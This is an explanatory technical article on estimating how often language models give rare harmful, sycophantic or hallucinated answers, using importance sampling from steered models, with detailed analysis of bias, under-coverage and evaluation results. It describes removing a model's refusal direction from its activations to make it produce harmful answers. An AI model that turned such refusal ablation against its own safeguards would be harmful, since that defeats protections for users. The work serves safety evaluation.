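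A few tokens also show much larger disagreements than the average. In the *Diagnosing* experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the largest gaps in token log-probability were close to 1.0, which is a factor of about 2.7 in a single token's probability. The gaps can be much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a rounding difference may change which sub-networks a token goes through. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that two programs gave to the same tokens in one such model after training. The ratio of the probabilities averaged about 7, and its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few extreme tokens dominated the averages.

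All these measurements come from reinforcement learning, so any effect on rare-event estimates is extrapolated from them. The effect is probably small compared with the other errors in estimating a rare event for short answers from ordinary models, but it may not be for long answers from mixture-of-experts models.

The bias arises when the tester divides by a recomputed $q$ instead of the $q$ used to draw the tokens. Recording each token's probability as the program samples it solves this, and Yu and colleagues require the same for their own correction. The estimate then describes the target model as run by the program that computed the numerator, $p$, and that program may differ slightly from the one that serves users. Another option is to use one program for everything. *Diagnosing* reports building a generator that matches its scoring program bit for bit, with some loss of speed.

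Reinforcement learning researchers often cap extreme importance weights, which reduces variance but adds some bias. In a rare-event estimate, capping the weights can lower the estimate but never raise it. This is dangerous in a safety test because it can make a harmful behaviour look rarer than it is.

The average weight provides a partial check on the whole calculation. If the proposal can produce everything the target model can, the weights of all samples, harmful or not, should average 1. In the two-answer example, the 600 other outputs contribute 999 to the sum of the weights and the harmful ones contribute 1, for a total of 1,000 across 1,000 samples. An average of 50 would suggest a scoring mistake. An average below 1 is harder to interpret, because it also occurs when the sample misses a few outputs with very large weights.

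### Choosing the proposal before the final samples

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 samples at each of ten steering strengths. Each of the ten estimates is unbiased, but choosing which one to report can introduce bias. Reporting the highest estimate biases the result upwards. Reporting the one with the most even weights tends to bias the result downwards, because the weights look especially even when the samples happen to miss a heavily weighted answer.

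The solution is to use one set of samples to choose the proposal and a new set for the estimate. Angell and colleagues chose their settings on 10% of the StrongREJECT queries, then drew 1,000 outputs per query from the chosen proposal. Yang and colleagues trained their proposal, froze it, and then drew new samples for the estimate.

In principle, the tester can change the proposal during sampling, as long as each weight uses the proposal that sample was drawn from. Each term then still has mean $Q$, and so does the average of a fixed number of terms. But the estimate can be biased if the number of samples depends on the results. Suppose 1% of steered samples are harmful, all with the same weight, and the tester stops at the first harmful one. The estimate then averages about 4.7 times the true risk, because runs that stop early give very high values.

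### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The self-normalised estimator replaces $N$ with the sum of the weights:

$$\tilde Q=\frac{\sum_i w(y_i)\,h(y_i)}{\sum_i w(y_i)}.$$

Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change this version of the estimate, so it works when the tester knows a distribution only up to a constant. For example, a tester might favour outputs with a high score $s(y)$ by making each output's probability proportional to $p(y)e^{s(y)}$. Calculating the exact probabilities would require a sum over all possible outputs, which is too large to compute. The constant must be the same for every output, so a model's raw token scores can't be used this way, because their normalising constant changes with each prefix.

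The estimate $\tilde Q$ is biased. With a single sample, the weight cancels, and $\tilde Q$ is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Its average in the two-answer example is then 0.4, the steered model's rate, although the true risk is 0.001. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. If all the harmless outputs in that example have the same weight, the bias is about 0.2% of the true risk at 1,000 samples. The estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the sample grows.

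The self-normalised version also needs the stronger condition that Angell and colleagues state. The proposal must be able to produce harmless outputs as well, because they now count in the denominator. Neither Angell and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues need this version, because they can compute exact probabilities under both the target model and their proposals.

### Logarithms, repeated queries and the largest of many estimates

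An unbiased estimate of a risk can give a biased estimate of a quantity computed from it, such as its logarithm. Suppose the true risk is 0.001 and a method returns 0.0002 half the time and 0.0018 half the time. The method is unbiased because its estimates average 0.001. But risks that span many orders of magnitude are usually expressed on a logarithmic scale, and the average of the logarithms corresponds to a risk of 0.0006. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average whenever the estimate varies, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

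Estimates of zero make this worse, since zero has no logarithm. Angell and colleagues raise any estimate below $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-6}$ when they compare methods. If a query's risk is $10^{-4}$, plain sampling with 1,000 answers finds no instance of the behaviour about 90% of the time, and the error is then counted as two orders of magnitude. With a floor of $10^{-8}$ it would be four, so the average error depends partly on an arbitrary choice of floor. Yang and colleagues instead count zeros as infinite errors and report the error that 95% of the estimates stay within.

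The estimated chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ tries is biased in the same direction. At a risk of 0.001 and 1,000 tries, the true chance is 63%. The two possible estimates give 18% and 84%, which average 51%. The expected *number* of harmful answers is $n$ times the risk, so its estimate remains unbiased.

Taking the largest of many estimates causes an upward bias, because an estimate is more likely to be the largest if its error is positive. Suppose 25 wordings of a request each have a true risk of 0.001, and a method returns 0.01 a tenth of the time and zero otherwise. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the 25 is 0.01 in 93% of experiments, so on average it is about nine times too high. Similarly, if a developer compares several versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will tend to understate the version's risk.

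Angell and colleagues looked for such a worst case. They asked xAI's chatbot Grok-3 for 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful queries, and estimated the risk of each rewrite from 500 steered samples. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from $9.3\times10^{-7}$ for the original wording to 0.19 for the worst rewrite. Choosing the rewrite with the highest estimate must account for some of these increases. But for 100 of the queries, the researchers also drew 100 new answers from the target model itself, for both the original wording and the worst rewrite, and these answers show that selection can't account for most of the increases.

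| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, original wording | Queries with a harmful answer, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These new answers were not used to choose the rewrites, so they have no selection bias. They show that wording matters a great deal, but 100 answers are too few to confirm the size of any risk much below 1%.

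### The ideal proposal

For any event there is a proposal that gives the exact answer from a single sample. It is the target model conditioned on the event:

$$q^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,h(y)}{Q}.$$

The ideal sampling model produces only event outputs, in the same proportions as the target model, so it would give answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time. Both answers would then have a weight of 0.001, so every sample would give the true risk. The steered model in the example falls short of this because 60% of its outputs are harmless and it amplifies B four times as much as A.

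The formula contains $Q$, which is the unknown. The same obstacle appears when generating the text one token at a time. Let $g$ be the probability that the target model, continuing from a given prefix, ends up in the event. The ideal proposal multiplies each token's ordinary probability by the factor by which that token changes $g$:

$$q^*(v\mid\text{prefix})=p(v\mid\text{prefix})\,\frac{g(\text{prefix}+v)}{g(\text{prefix})}.$$

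In the earlier example with two openings, half of the compliant answers are harmful and none of the refusals are. So $g$ is 0.0005 before the first token and 0.5 after a compliant opening, and the ideal proposal complies with probability $0.001\times0.5/0.0005=1$. Yang and colleagues point out that computing $g$ exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and that its value before the first token is the query risk.

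A tester could still draw from $q^*$ by sampling the target model and discarding everything outside the event. Each sample would take about $1/Q$ attempts, so this takes as much compute as plain sampling. The tester also couldn't estimate the risk from the samples alone, because their weights all equal $Q$, which is unknown. Self-normalising doesn't help, because every output is in the event and so the estimate is always 1.

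## Why can an unbiased estimate still be badly wrong?

An unbiased estimate can be far too low in almost every run, as long as a few runs are high enough to bring the average up to the true value. This happens when the proposal hardly ever produces some of the outputs that make up the event. A tester who runs the experiment once will probably get one of the low estimates, and nothing in the samples will look wrong.

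### An event with two forms

Suppose a model answers a query harmfully with probability $10^{-4}$, either bluntly or by warning the user about the law and then giving the instructions anyway. (Angell and colleagues print a harmful answer about forging a passport that follows the second pattern.) Steering against refusal makes blunt answers very common, but suppose it also suppresses the warnings. The table uses invented numbers and gives all answers of one form the same weight.

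| | Target probability | Proposal probability | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answers | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.5 | $4\times10^{-5}$ | 500 |
| Answers with a warning | $8\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 80 | 0.001 |
| Harmless answers | 0.9999 | 0.499999 | about 2 | 500 |

The chance that 1,000 samples contain no answer with a warning is $(1-10^{-6})^{1000}$, or about 99.9%. The estimate is then about $500\times4\times10^{-5}/1000=2\times10^{-5}$, a fifth of the true risk. About one run in a thousand does contain such an answer. Its weight of 80 pushes the estimate up to about 0.08, which is 800 times too high. The average over all runs is

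$$0.999\times(2\times10^{-5})+0.001\times0.08\approx10^{-4},$$

exactly as unbiasedness requires, but no single run comes close to it.

A tester with one of the ordinary runs would calculate a standard error of about 3% and report a 95% interval from roughly $1.9\times10^{-5}$ to $2.1\times10^{-5}$. The average weight of all samples, which can expose some scoring mistakes, wouldn't reveal the missing answers. It should be 1, and without those answers its expected value is 0.99992. Random variation in a sample of this size is hundreds of times larger than that gap.

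The proposal in this example makes answers with a warning 80 times rarer than they are in the target model. Under-coverage can also affect outputs that steering has made more common. If the proposal instead produced answers with a warning with probability 0.001, they would be 12.5 times as common as in the target model, but blunt answers would be 25,000 times as common. With 1,000 samples per run, 37% of runs would still contain no warnings and give an estimate of $2\times10^{-5}$. Another 37% would contain one warning and give the correct value, and the rest would give estimates of $1.8\times10^{-4}$ or more.

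### Two sources of variance

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Let $r$ be the probability of the event under the proposal, $q_E$ the proposal's distribution over event outputs only, and $q^*$ the ideal proposal, which is the target model's distribution over the same outputs. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Q)=\frac{Q^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2(q^*\,\|\,q_E)}{r}\right].$$

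The first term is *event scarcity*. It is large when the proposal rarely produces the event, and it falls to zero when every sample is an event output. The second is *weight dispersion*. It depends on the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the proposal's mix of event outputs is from the target model's mix:

$$\chi^2(q^*\,\|\,q_E)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_E}\left[\left(\frac{q^*(y)}{q_E(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

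The divergence is zero if the proposal amplifies every event output by the same factor. In the two-form example, 80% of the target model's harmful answers carry a warning, compared with two in a million of the proposal's. Squaring the target's share and dividing by the proposal's gives a divergence of about 320,000.

| | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
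| Plain sampling, risk $10^{-4}$ | 9,999 | 0 | about 1 million |
| Steered model, two-form example | 1 | 640,000 | about 64 million |
| Steered model, earlier example with answers A and B | 1.5 | 0.9 | 240 |

The steered model in the two-form example produces the event in half of its samples, but it needs 64 times as many samples as plain sampling to give an equally precise estimate. Steering removed nearly all the scarcity but added a much larger amount of dispersion. In the earlier example, the proposal amplified answer B four times as much as answer A, which did little harm.

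A tester can estimate $r$ well by counting event outputs. The divergence is harder to estimate because it requires samples of the outputs that the proposal rarely produces.

### What effective sample size can't detect

The usual diagnostic for uneven weights is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Four samples with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one weight is ten times each of the others, the effective sample size falls to about 1.6, because that sample largely determines the result. For a rare event, it is more relevant to calculate the effective sample size using only the outputs where the event occurs. Dividing this effective sample size by the number of those outputs gives a ratio of at most 1.

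In an ordinary run of the two-form example, the 500 harmful samples are all blunt answers with the same weight, so the in-event effective sample size is 500 out of 500. In the one run in a thousand that includes a warning, it falls to about 1 out of 501. The effective sample size is therefore low only in the runs that contain evidence about warnings, which make up most of the event.

With unlimited samples, the in-event ratio would approach $1/(1+\chi^2)$, or about one in 320,000. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) calls this connection between effective sample size and chi-square divergence well known. But the connection holds in the limit, and the ratio from a small sample can be arbitrarily far from that limit. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the event. Most batches of samples missed the other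 side completely, so the divergence calculated from them was far below the true value.

The version that includes every sample has a different weakness. A tester could measure this ratio perfectly and still learn nothing about the missing answers. In the two-form example, it would be about half the number of samples even in the limit, because the harmless answers dominate both sums and the warnings are too small a part of the target distribution to change the result.

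The estimated variance can also be small when the estimate is badly wrong. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that for any chosen tolerance, the estimated variance will probably drop below it by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however badly the proposal fits the target. The paper's upper limit on that sample size is about $2\times10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows a problem in principle but doesn't predict what will happen in practice.

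Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and trusting the estimate if this average is below, say, 1%. For the harmful samples in the two-form example, the share is 0.2%, so the estimate would pass. They give a similar counterexample, in which half of the target's probability is on a single point that the proposal rarely draws. A low effective sample size or a dominant weight is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but weights of similar size are a much weaker reason to trust it.

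### How many samples are enough?

The main result of Chatterjee and Diaconis is a rule for the number of samples that importance sampling needs. For a rare event, it is roughly $e^{D}$, where

$$D=\sum_y q^*(y)\ln\frac{q^*(y)}{q(y)}$$

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal $q^*$ and the actual proposal $q$. It is the average, over the harmful outputs that the target model would produce, of the logarithm of how far the proposal falls short of the ideal. Well above $e^D$ samples, the estimate is probably close to the true value. Well below it, the estimate is probably too low. For a safety test, that is the more dangerous direction.

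We can check the rule against plain sampling, where each output in the event is $1/Q$ times as probable under the ideal proposal as under the actual one. This gives $e^D=1/Q$, which is the number of samples needed for one expected hit. In the earlier example with answers A and B, $e^D$ is about 3.

The rule works best when the logarithm of $q^*/q$ is nearly the same for most event outputs. In the two-form example, the ratio is 0.4 for blunt answers but 800,000 for answers with a warning. The formula gives a sample size of about 44,000, but a run of that size has only a 4% chance of including an answer with a warning. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a margin for the spread of the logarithms, here a factor of several hundred in each direction.

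*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with an exact condition. For a sequence of problems in which the event may become rarer or the outputs longer, the estimate's relative error shrinks to zero if and only if $q^*(y)/(N\,q(y))$ shrinks to zero for event outputs $y$ drawn from the target model. In practice, $N$ has to be much larger than $q^*/q$ for nearly all the harmful answers that users would see. For the two-form example, this means much more than 800,000 samples, which agrees with the chance of drawing a warning.

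A tester can also check this condition with little compute, but only when plain sampling can find the event. Any harmful answer from the unsteered model is a sample from the ideal proposal, and the tester can compute its weight by scoring the text under both models. In the two-form example, 30,000 plain samples have a 91% chance of containing at least one answer with a warning, and its weight of 80 would reveal the problem. At a query risk of $10^{-9}$, plain sampling would find no such answers.

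Tuning the proposal on weighted samples can't replace this test. Angell and colleagues choose their steering settings by minimising an estimate of $D$ calculated from the weighted outputs of several steered models. This is a sensible way to choose among proposals, but if none of those models produces a particular kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves it out. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that any diagnostic that relies on importance sampling is likely to fail in this way.

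### Why long answers are harder

The weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches compound. Chatterjee and Diaconis analyse a case with binary choices, which can represent an answer with two possible tokens at each step. Suppose the ideal proposal chooses the first token 70% of the time at every step, and the actual proposal chooses it 50% of the time. Each token then adds about 0.082 to $D$, so $e^D$ is about 2 for 10 tokens, 3,700 for 100, 14 million for 200 and $7\times10^{17}$ for 500.

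They also simulated the 100-step case with up to a million samples. The true answer was 1 by construction, so they could compare the actual error with the error estimated from the samples. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, which falsely suggested that the estimate had converged.

A tester who knew the true variance would make the opposite mistake and overestimate how many samples are needed. Based on variance, the 100-step case needs about 2.8 million samples, over 700 times the number from the $e^D$ rule. Most of the variance comes from extremely large weights that are so rare that typical runs don't contain them, and those runs may be accurate anyway. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes an extreme case in which the mean squared error is infinite but the average absolute error may still be moderate.

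Only generated tokens add ratios to the product. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer query gives both models more text to condition on but doesn't lengthen the product. A longer answer does add ratios, but $D$ stops growing if the proposal matches the ideal after the first few tokens. In the binary example, $D$ keeps growing because the proposal differs from the ideal at every step.

### Mixing in the target model

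A tester can limit the error from under-coverage by drawing some of the samples from the target model. The two ways to do this give very different guarantees.

To mix whole outputs, the tester picks a model at random before each answer. With a mixing share of 0.1, the target model writes the entire answer 10% of the time and the steered model writes it otherwise. The probability of an answer under this proposal is

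$$q_{\text{mix}}(y)=0.1\,p(y)+0.9\,q(y)\ \geq\ 0.1\,p(y),$$

so its weight $p(y)/q_{\text{mix}}(y)$ can't exceed 10, whatever its length.

Angell and colleagues mix at every token, so the weight of a $T$-token answer can be as high as $10^T$. Suppose the steered model gives each token of a 20-token answer half the probability that the target model gives it. Without mixing, the weight is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Mixing at every token reduces each token's ratio from 2 to $1/(0.1+0.9\times0.5)\approx1.82$, and the weight to about 156,000. Mixing whole outputs instead reduces the weight to just under 10.

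Token-level mixing may still be useful because it moves every sampled answer closer to what the target model would write. That can even out the weights when the steered model is a moderately good proposal, but it provides little protection when the proposal is bad. A tester could also use a token-level mixture as the steered part of a whole-output mixture.

Even the stronger cap doesn't solve the two-form example. With whole-output mixing, the proposal produces an answer with a warning about 9 times in a million, mostly when the output is drawn from the target model. More than 99% of runs with 1,000 samples still contain no warnings and give an estimate of about $2\times10^{-5}$. The other runs give about 0.009 instead of 0.08. The number of samples needed for a 10% relative error falls from 64 million to about 7 million, but plain sampling needs 1 million.

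This is close to the general guarantee that, with a mixing share of 0.1, the tester never needs more than about ten times as many samples as plain sampling would. The mixture protects against a proposal that is much worse than no steering. It doesn't help find forms of the event that the steered model rarely produces, because it finds them only through the 10% of samples drawn by plain sampling.

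### Checking an estimate against a reference value

Diagnostics calculated from the samples can miss whole parts of the event, so researchers test their methods on cases where they have a reference value from another source. The simplest source is brute force, which means plain sampling with far more samples, such as the 10,000 answers per query that Angell and colleagues used.

These counts are noisy when hits are scarce, so even a perfect method would often seem to disagree with them. The comparison also leaves out every query with no hits in 10,000 answers, which distorts the results for the rarest events that remain. A query with a true risk of $10^{-5}$ is included only if it happened to get a hit, and its measured risk is then at least $10^{-4}$. A correct estimate would therefore look at least ten times too low.

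A brute-force reference of 10,000 plain samples cannot test the smallest estimates. For one StrongREJECT question, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated a risk of $5.0\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4. Even if the true risk were a million times higher, the 10,000 samples would probably contain no hits. The estimate may be right, but under-coverage could also produce a very low figure.

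Yang and colleagues get much better references by choosing an event with a convenient structure. The event is that a particular token $v$ appears somewhere in an output of $L$ tokens. Instead of waiting for the model to draw $v$, they add up the probability that it comes next at each position until its first appearance:

$$\hat Q_{\text{ref}}(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}p(v\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\;\mathbf{1}[v\text{ has not yet appeared}].$$

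A token $v$ can appear for the first time at only one position. If we add up the model's probability of $v$ at each position, up to and including its first appearance, the average of this sum over the target model's outputs is therefore exactly the probability that $v$ appears. For example, if $v$ has a probability of $10^{-9}$ at each of 50 positions and the model never draws it, the sample still contributes $5\times10^{-8}$ instead of zero. The model already computes the probability of every token at every position, so one set of outputs gives a reference value for every token in the vocabulary.

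These references used 1,024,000 outputs from the target model. The rarest event tested for 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small was the token "ThumbnailImage", with a probability of $3.97\times10^{-9}$. Its reference had a relative standard error of 0.74%. Counting hits in the same number of outputs would have given 0.004 on average, and plain sampling would need more than four trillion outputs to be as precise.

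The formula is exact, but the reference value is still an average over random samples. The formula helps less if the token is likely only after a rare prefix. For example, the tested token "iminary" probably depends heavily on whether the text before it ends in "prel". In such cases, most outputs contribute almost nothing to the average and a few contribute a lot, which is also what makes importance sampling unreliable.

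References also become less precise as events become more complicated. The table gives the rarest event of each kind for ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. Each reference uses 512,000 outputs.

| Event | Probability | Relative standard error of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "the", "was" and "connect" appear in that order | $1.25\times10^{-6}$ | 7.2% |
| The same three tokens appear in any order | $3.72\times10^{-6}$ | 9.2% |
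| A classifier's profanity score exceeds 0.999 | $8.59\times10^{-5}$ | 15.1% |

For the first two events, the formula replaces only the last token draw with its probability, so the model must produce the other tokens by chance. For the profanity event, Yang and colleagues count hits instead, and their reference value is based on 44 of them. There is no comparable formula for a judge's verdict on a long harmful answer either. The most precise tests of these methods therefore use events that least resemble those that matter for safety.

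### Scoring a method over many runs

With a reference value, researchers can run a method many times and measure how far its estimates usually are from the truth. A standard measure is the relative mean squared error, the average of $(\hat Q/Q-1)^2$. Yang and colleagues argue against it because it treats overestimates and underestimates so differently. The squared relative error of an underestimate is at most 1, while that of an estimate 100 times too high is 9,801.

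In the two-form example with 1,000 samples, the true relative mean squared error is 640. A researcher who repeats the experiment 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing only underestimates, and would then measure an error of about 0.64. Plain sampling with the same budget has a true error of about 10, so the steered proposal would usually look about 16 times better than plain sampling when it is 64 times worse. A program that always reported zero would have an error of 1 and also appear to beat plain sampling. Similarly, in experiments by Yang and colleagues, the token "TheNitrome" had the worst estimates, widely scattered and mostly too low, but showed the largest apparent improvement over plain sampling.

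They use the *quantile log error* instead. It is the 95th percentile, over repeated runs, of

$$\left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat Q}{Q}\right|,$$

so a value of 1 means that at least 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the reference. Estimates of $10Q$ and $Q/10$ count as equally wrong. If more than 5% of runs report zero, the quantile log error is infinite.

The quantile log error is much more stable because a single extreme run barely affects it. However, it ignores the worst 5% of runs, and a proposal can score well on it despite under-coverage. In the two-form example, nearly all estimates are five times too low, so the quantile log error is about 0.7. Although the steered proposal misses four-fifths of the event, it meets a factor-of-ten standard with 1,000 samples, while plain sampling needs about 30,000. If the missing form made up 99% of the event, the quantile log error would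 be about 2 and the proposal would fail.

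## How accurate are estimates made from steered models?

Estimates from steered models broadly agree with plain sampling when a query's chance of getting a harmful answer is about one in ten thousand or higher. Estimates for rarer harmful answers have not been checked directly. Most of the evidence comes from Angell and colleagues, who presented their method at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They report that it matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

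### The three settings of the proposal

To sample harmful answers, Angell and colleagues weaken the model's tendency to refuse. They first find a refusal direction $r$, a vector of length 1 that separates the model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. At every layer and token, they then replace the activations $h$ with

$$\tilde h=h-\lambda\,r\,(r^\top h).$$

The number $r^\top h$ is the component of the activations $h$ in the refusal direction $r$. A steering strength $\lambda$ of 1 removes this component completely, and 0.5 removes half of it. The best strength for estimation is often below 1.

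The second setting is the mixing share $\alpha$, the weight that the target model gets when the sampler draws a token. The third is the switching point $s$, after which the target model writes the rest of the answer alone. If $p_\lambda$ is the steered model, the proposal for token $t$ is

$$q(y_t\mid\text{prefix})=\begin{cases}\alpha\,p(y_t\mid\text{prefix})+(1-\alpha)\,p_\lambda(y_t\mid\text{prefix}) & t\le s\\ p(y_t\mid\text{prefix}) & t>s.\end{cases}$$

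The importance weight therefore stops changing at token $s$ and can never exceed $\alpha^{-s}$. If the target model has half the weight and the switch comes after five tokens, the cap is 32, so the estimate needs at most about 32 times as many samples as plain sampling. The cap quickly becomes too large to be useful if the target model's share is smaller or the switch comes later.

Early switching works well when the first few tokens determine whether the model complies. In the earlier example with two openings, the target model produces the compliant one with probability 0.001, and half of the answers that follow it are harmful. Suppose steering raises the probability of the compliant opening to 0.5, and the target model then writes the rest of the answer. A quarter of the samples are then harmful, each with a weight of 0.002. About 300 samples give a relative error of 10%, compared with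 about 200,000 for plain sampling.

Some harmful answers begin like refusals and turn harmful later. A proposal that steers only the opening makes these answers slightly rarer. If one in 10,000 refusing openings leads to a harmful answer, the query risk is 0.0006 instead of 0.0005, but about 95% of runs with 1,000 samples would contain none of these answers and would miss the extra 0.0001. Switching back to the unsteered model later allows more steering, but it also adds more ratios to the weight.

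### Choosing the settings

No single steering strength, mixing share and switching point is best for every model. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for rare events. It looks for the settings $\phi=(\lambda,\alpha,s)$ that bring the proposal $q_\phi$ closest to the ideal proposal $q^*$, as measured by the divergence $D$ that governs the necessary sample size. Only one part of $D$ depends on the settings:

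$$-\sum_y q^*(y)\ln q_\phi(y).$$

Sampling from $q^*$ takes a lot of compute, so the method estimates this sum from weighted samples from other proposals. On StrongREJECT, the method uses 10% of the queries.

1. For each sample, pick settings $\phi_i$ at random and generate an answer $y_i$ with them.
2. Have the judge decide whether the answer is harmful, so that $h(y_i)$ is 1 or 0.
3. For each candidate $\phi$, compute

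$$\hat L(\phi)=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q_{\phi_i}(y_i)}\,h(y_i)\,\ln q_\phi(y_i).$$

4. Choose the candidate with the lowest $\hat L$, and draw new samples from it for the estimates.

The third step requires no new answers. The tester computes how probable each existing harmful answer would have been under the candidate settings, then picks the settings that make those answers most probable, counting each answer according to its weight.

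This can favour a proposal that produces fewer harmful answers. In the earlier example, the target model gives answer A four times as often as answer B. The table compares the steered model from that example with an invented, more strongly steered one.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Harmful in total | Cross-entropy | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild steering | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 1.61 | about 240 |
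| Strong steering | 0.1 | 0.8 | 90% | 1.89 | about 545 |

Strong steering more than doubles the share of harmful samples, but it also more than doubles the number of samples needed, because most of the extra harmful samples are the less typical answer B. The cross-entropy method correctly selects mild steering.

The formula for $\hat L$ leaves out a factor of $1/Q$, where $Q$ is the query risk. This is harmless for one query because the factor is the same for every candidate. A tester who adds up the scores of several queries needs to put it back. Otherwise, a query with a risk of 0.1 counts on average a thousand times as much as one with a risk of $10^{-4}$, and the chosen settings will suit the queries for which plain sampling already works.

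### Too little and too much steering

Angell and colleagues tested the selection rule by comparing the chosen proposal with others of different steering strengths. They drew 500 samples per query and measured the mean squared difference from a brute-force estimate based on 10,000 plain samples. The chosen proposal had the lowest error for every model they tested.

They explain this as a trade-off. Weak steering produces few harmful samples, while strong steering makes the weights uneven.

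The comparison varied the steering strength, so it doesn't show how much the mixing and the switching contribute. If the squared differences are between raw probabilities, the riskiest queries dominate the average. A 20% error on a risk of 0.1 then adds 40,000 times as much to the average as reporting zero for a risk of $10^{-4}$. In that case, the result would be good evidence that the rule chooses well for fairly common behaviours, but weak evidence that it does so for rare ones.

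### Results for harmful requests

The main experiment used the five models and the StrongREJECT requests from the 10,000-answer test described earlier. For each request, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from up to 1,000 weighted samples with the brute-force estimate from 10,000 plain samples. The weighted estimates approached the brute-force values in fewer samples than plain sampling did, and at 1,000 samples they generally agreed with those values for all five models.

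They also counted the requests for which each method estimated a non-zero risk. Plain sampling found far fewer with 1,000 samples than the steered method did with 500. A steered model can pass this test easily, because one harmful sample makes the estimate non-zero, however small its weight. The result shows that steering finds harmful answers, but it is little evidence that the estimated rates are right.

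The reported saving is also measured in samples rather than computing time. Mixing at every token requires running both the target model and the steered model at each step before the switch, which roughly doubles the computation for those tokens. The tester also has to find the steering direction and tune the settings, although this work is spread over all the queries. If there are many queries, a saving of 10 to 20 times should still outweigh the extra computation. Judging each answer takes the same amount of work either way, so the total work of judging falls by the same factor as the number of samples.

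### Sycophancy and hallucination

The second set of experiments used harmless questions. Angell and colleagues took 20 leading questions for sycophancy and 20 for hallucination from the persona vector work, and estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed each trait. They steered the models by adding a persona vector at one layer, which made the layer a fourth setting to tune. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. An answer counted as an event if both scores were at least 50.

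In one question, the user calls traditional nine-to-five work schedules outdated and asks whether the model agrees. In the paper's examples, an answer that gives arguments for and against gets the lowest sycophancy score, while one that begins by telling the user that many people share their opinion gets the highest. The event is therefore far less serious than the failures that motivate this research.

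The error measure was the average log-ratio between each estimate and a brute-force value from 10,000 plain samples. Steered estimates were at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, for both traits and both models. Steering helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions, as expected, since a few hundred plain samples already contain plenty of examples of a common behaviour. With only 20 questions per trait, though, a few could strongly affect the averages.

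Angell and colleagues say they chose questions with a non-negligible chance of misbehaviour because they needed brute-force values to compare with. A typical harmless question would almost never produce either trait. The experiments therefore did not test the method on behaviours too rare for plain sampling to measure, which would be its main use.

### What the claimed saving means at one in ten thousand

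In the paper's main example, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about $10^{-4}$. About 95% of the time, 500 plain samples would contain no examples of the behaviour, so this is a real improvement, but the precision it implies is modest.

If a behaviour has a probability of $10^{-4}$, 10,000 samples from the unsteered model contain one instance on average, and the standard error of the estimate is as large as the probability. If steering reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 20, 500 steered samples give the same standard error. This is enough to estimate the approximate order of magnitude of the probability, but not to determine whether a new safety measure has halved it.

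A better proposal could give much more accurate estimates from 500 samples. If half the samples were harmful and all the harmful ones had equal weights, the relative error would be about 4.5%. The steered model's estimates may be much less accurate than this because its weights are uneven. They may also be more accurate than they appear, since noise in the brute-force values counts as error in the steered estimates. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because a reference value based on one or two hits is too imprecise.

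### The queries that the comparison leaves out

Angell and colleagues leave out queries that had no hit in 10,000 plain samples. Their shares of requests with at least one harmful answer correspond to roughly the following numbers of requests out of 313.

| Model | Requests with a usable reference value | Requests without one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 311 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 232 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 113 |
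| Phi-4 | 85 | 228 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 56 | 257 |

The comparison covers nearly every request for the least safe model but fewer than a fifth for the safest. It doesn't test the estimates for requests like the 257 in the last row, which a developer with a well-trained model would care about most.

The excluded requests could still have revealed large overestimates, although not underestimates. If ten thousand answers to a request contain no hits, its risk is unlikely to exceed about $3\times10^{-4}$. A steered estimate of 0.01 would then almost certainly be wrong, and leaving the request out would hide the error.

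The comparison also doesn't show how accurate very small estimates are, because the floor described earlier makes an estimate of $10^{-12}$ count the same as one of $10^{-6}$.

### Estimates far below the reference values

The paper nevertheless reports much smaller numbers. For the question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, it estimates $5.0\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4, $1.4\times10^{-7}$ for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. There is no reference value to confirm any of these estimates.

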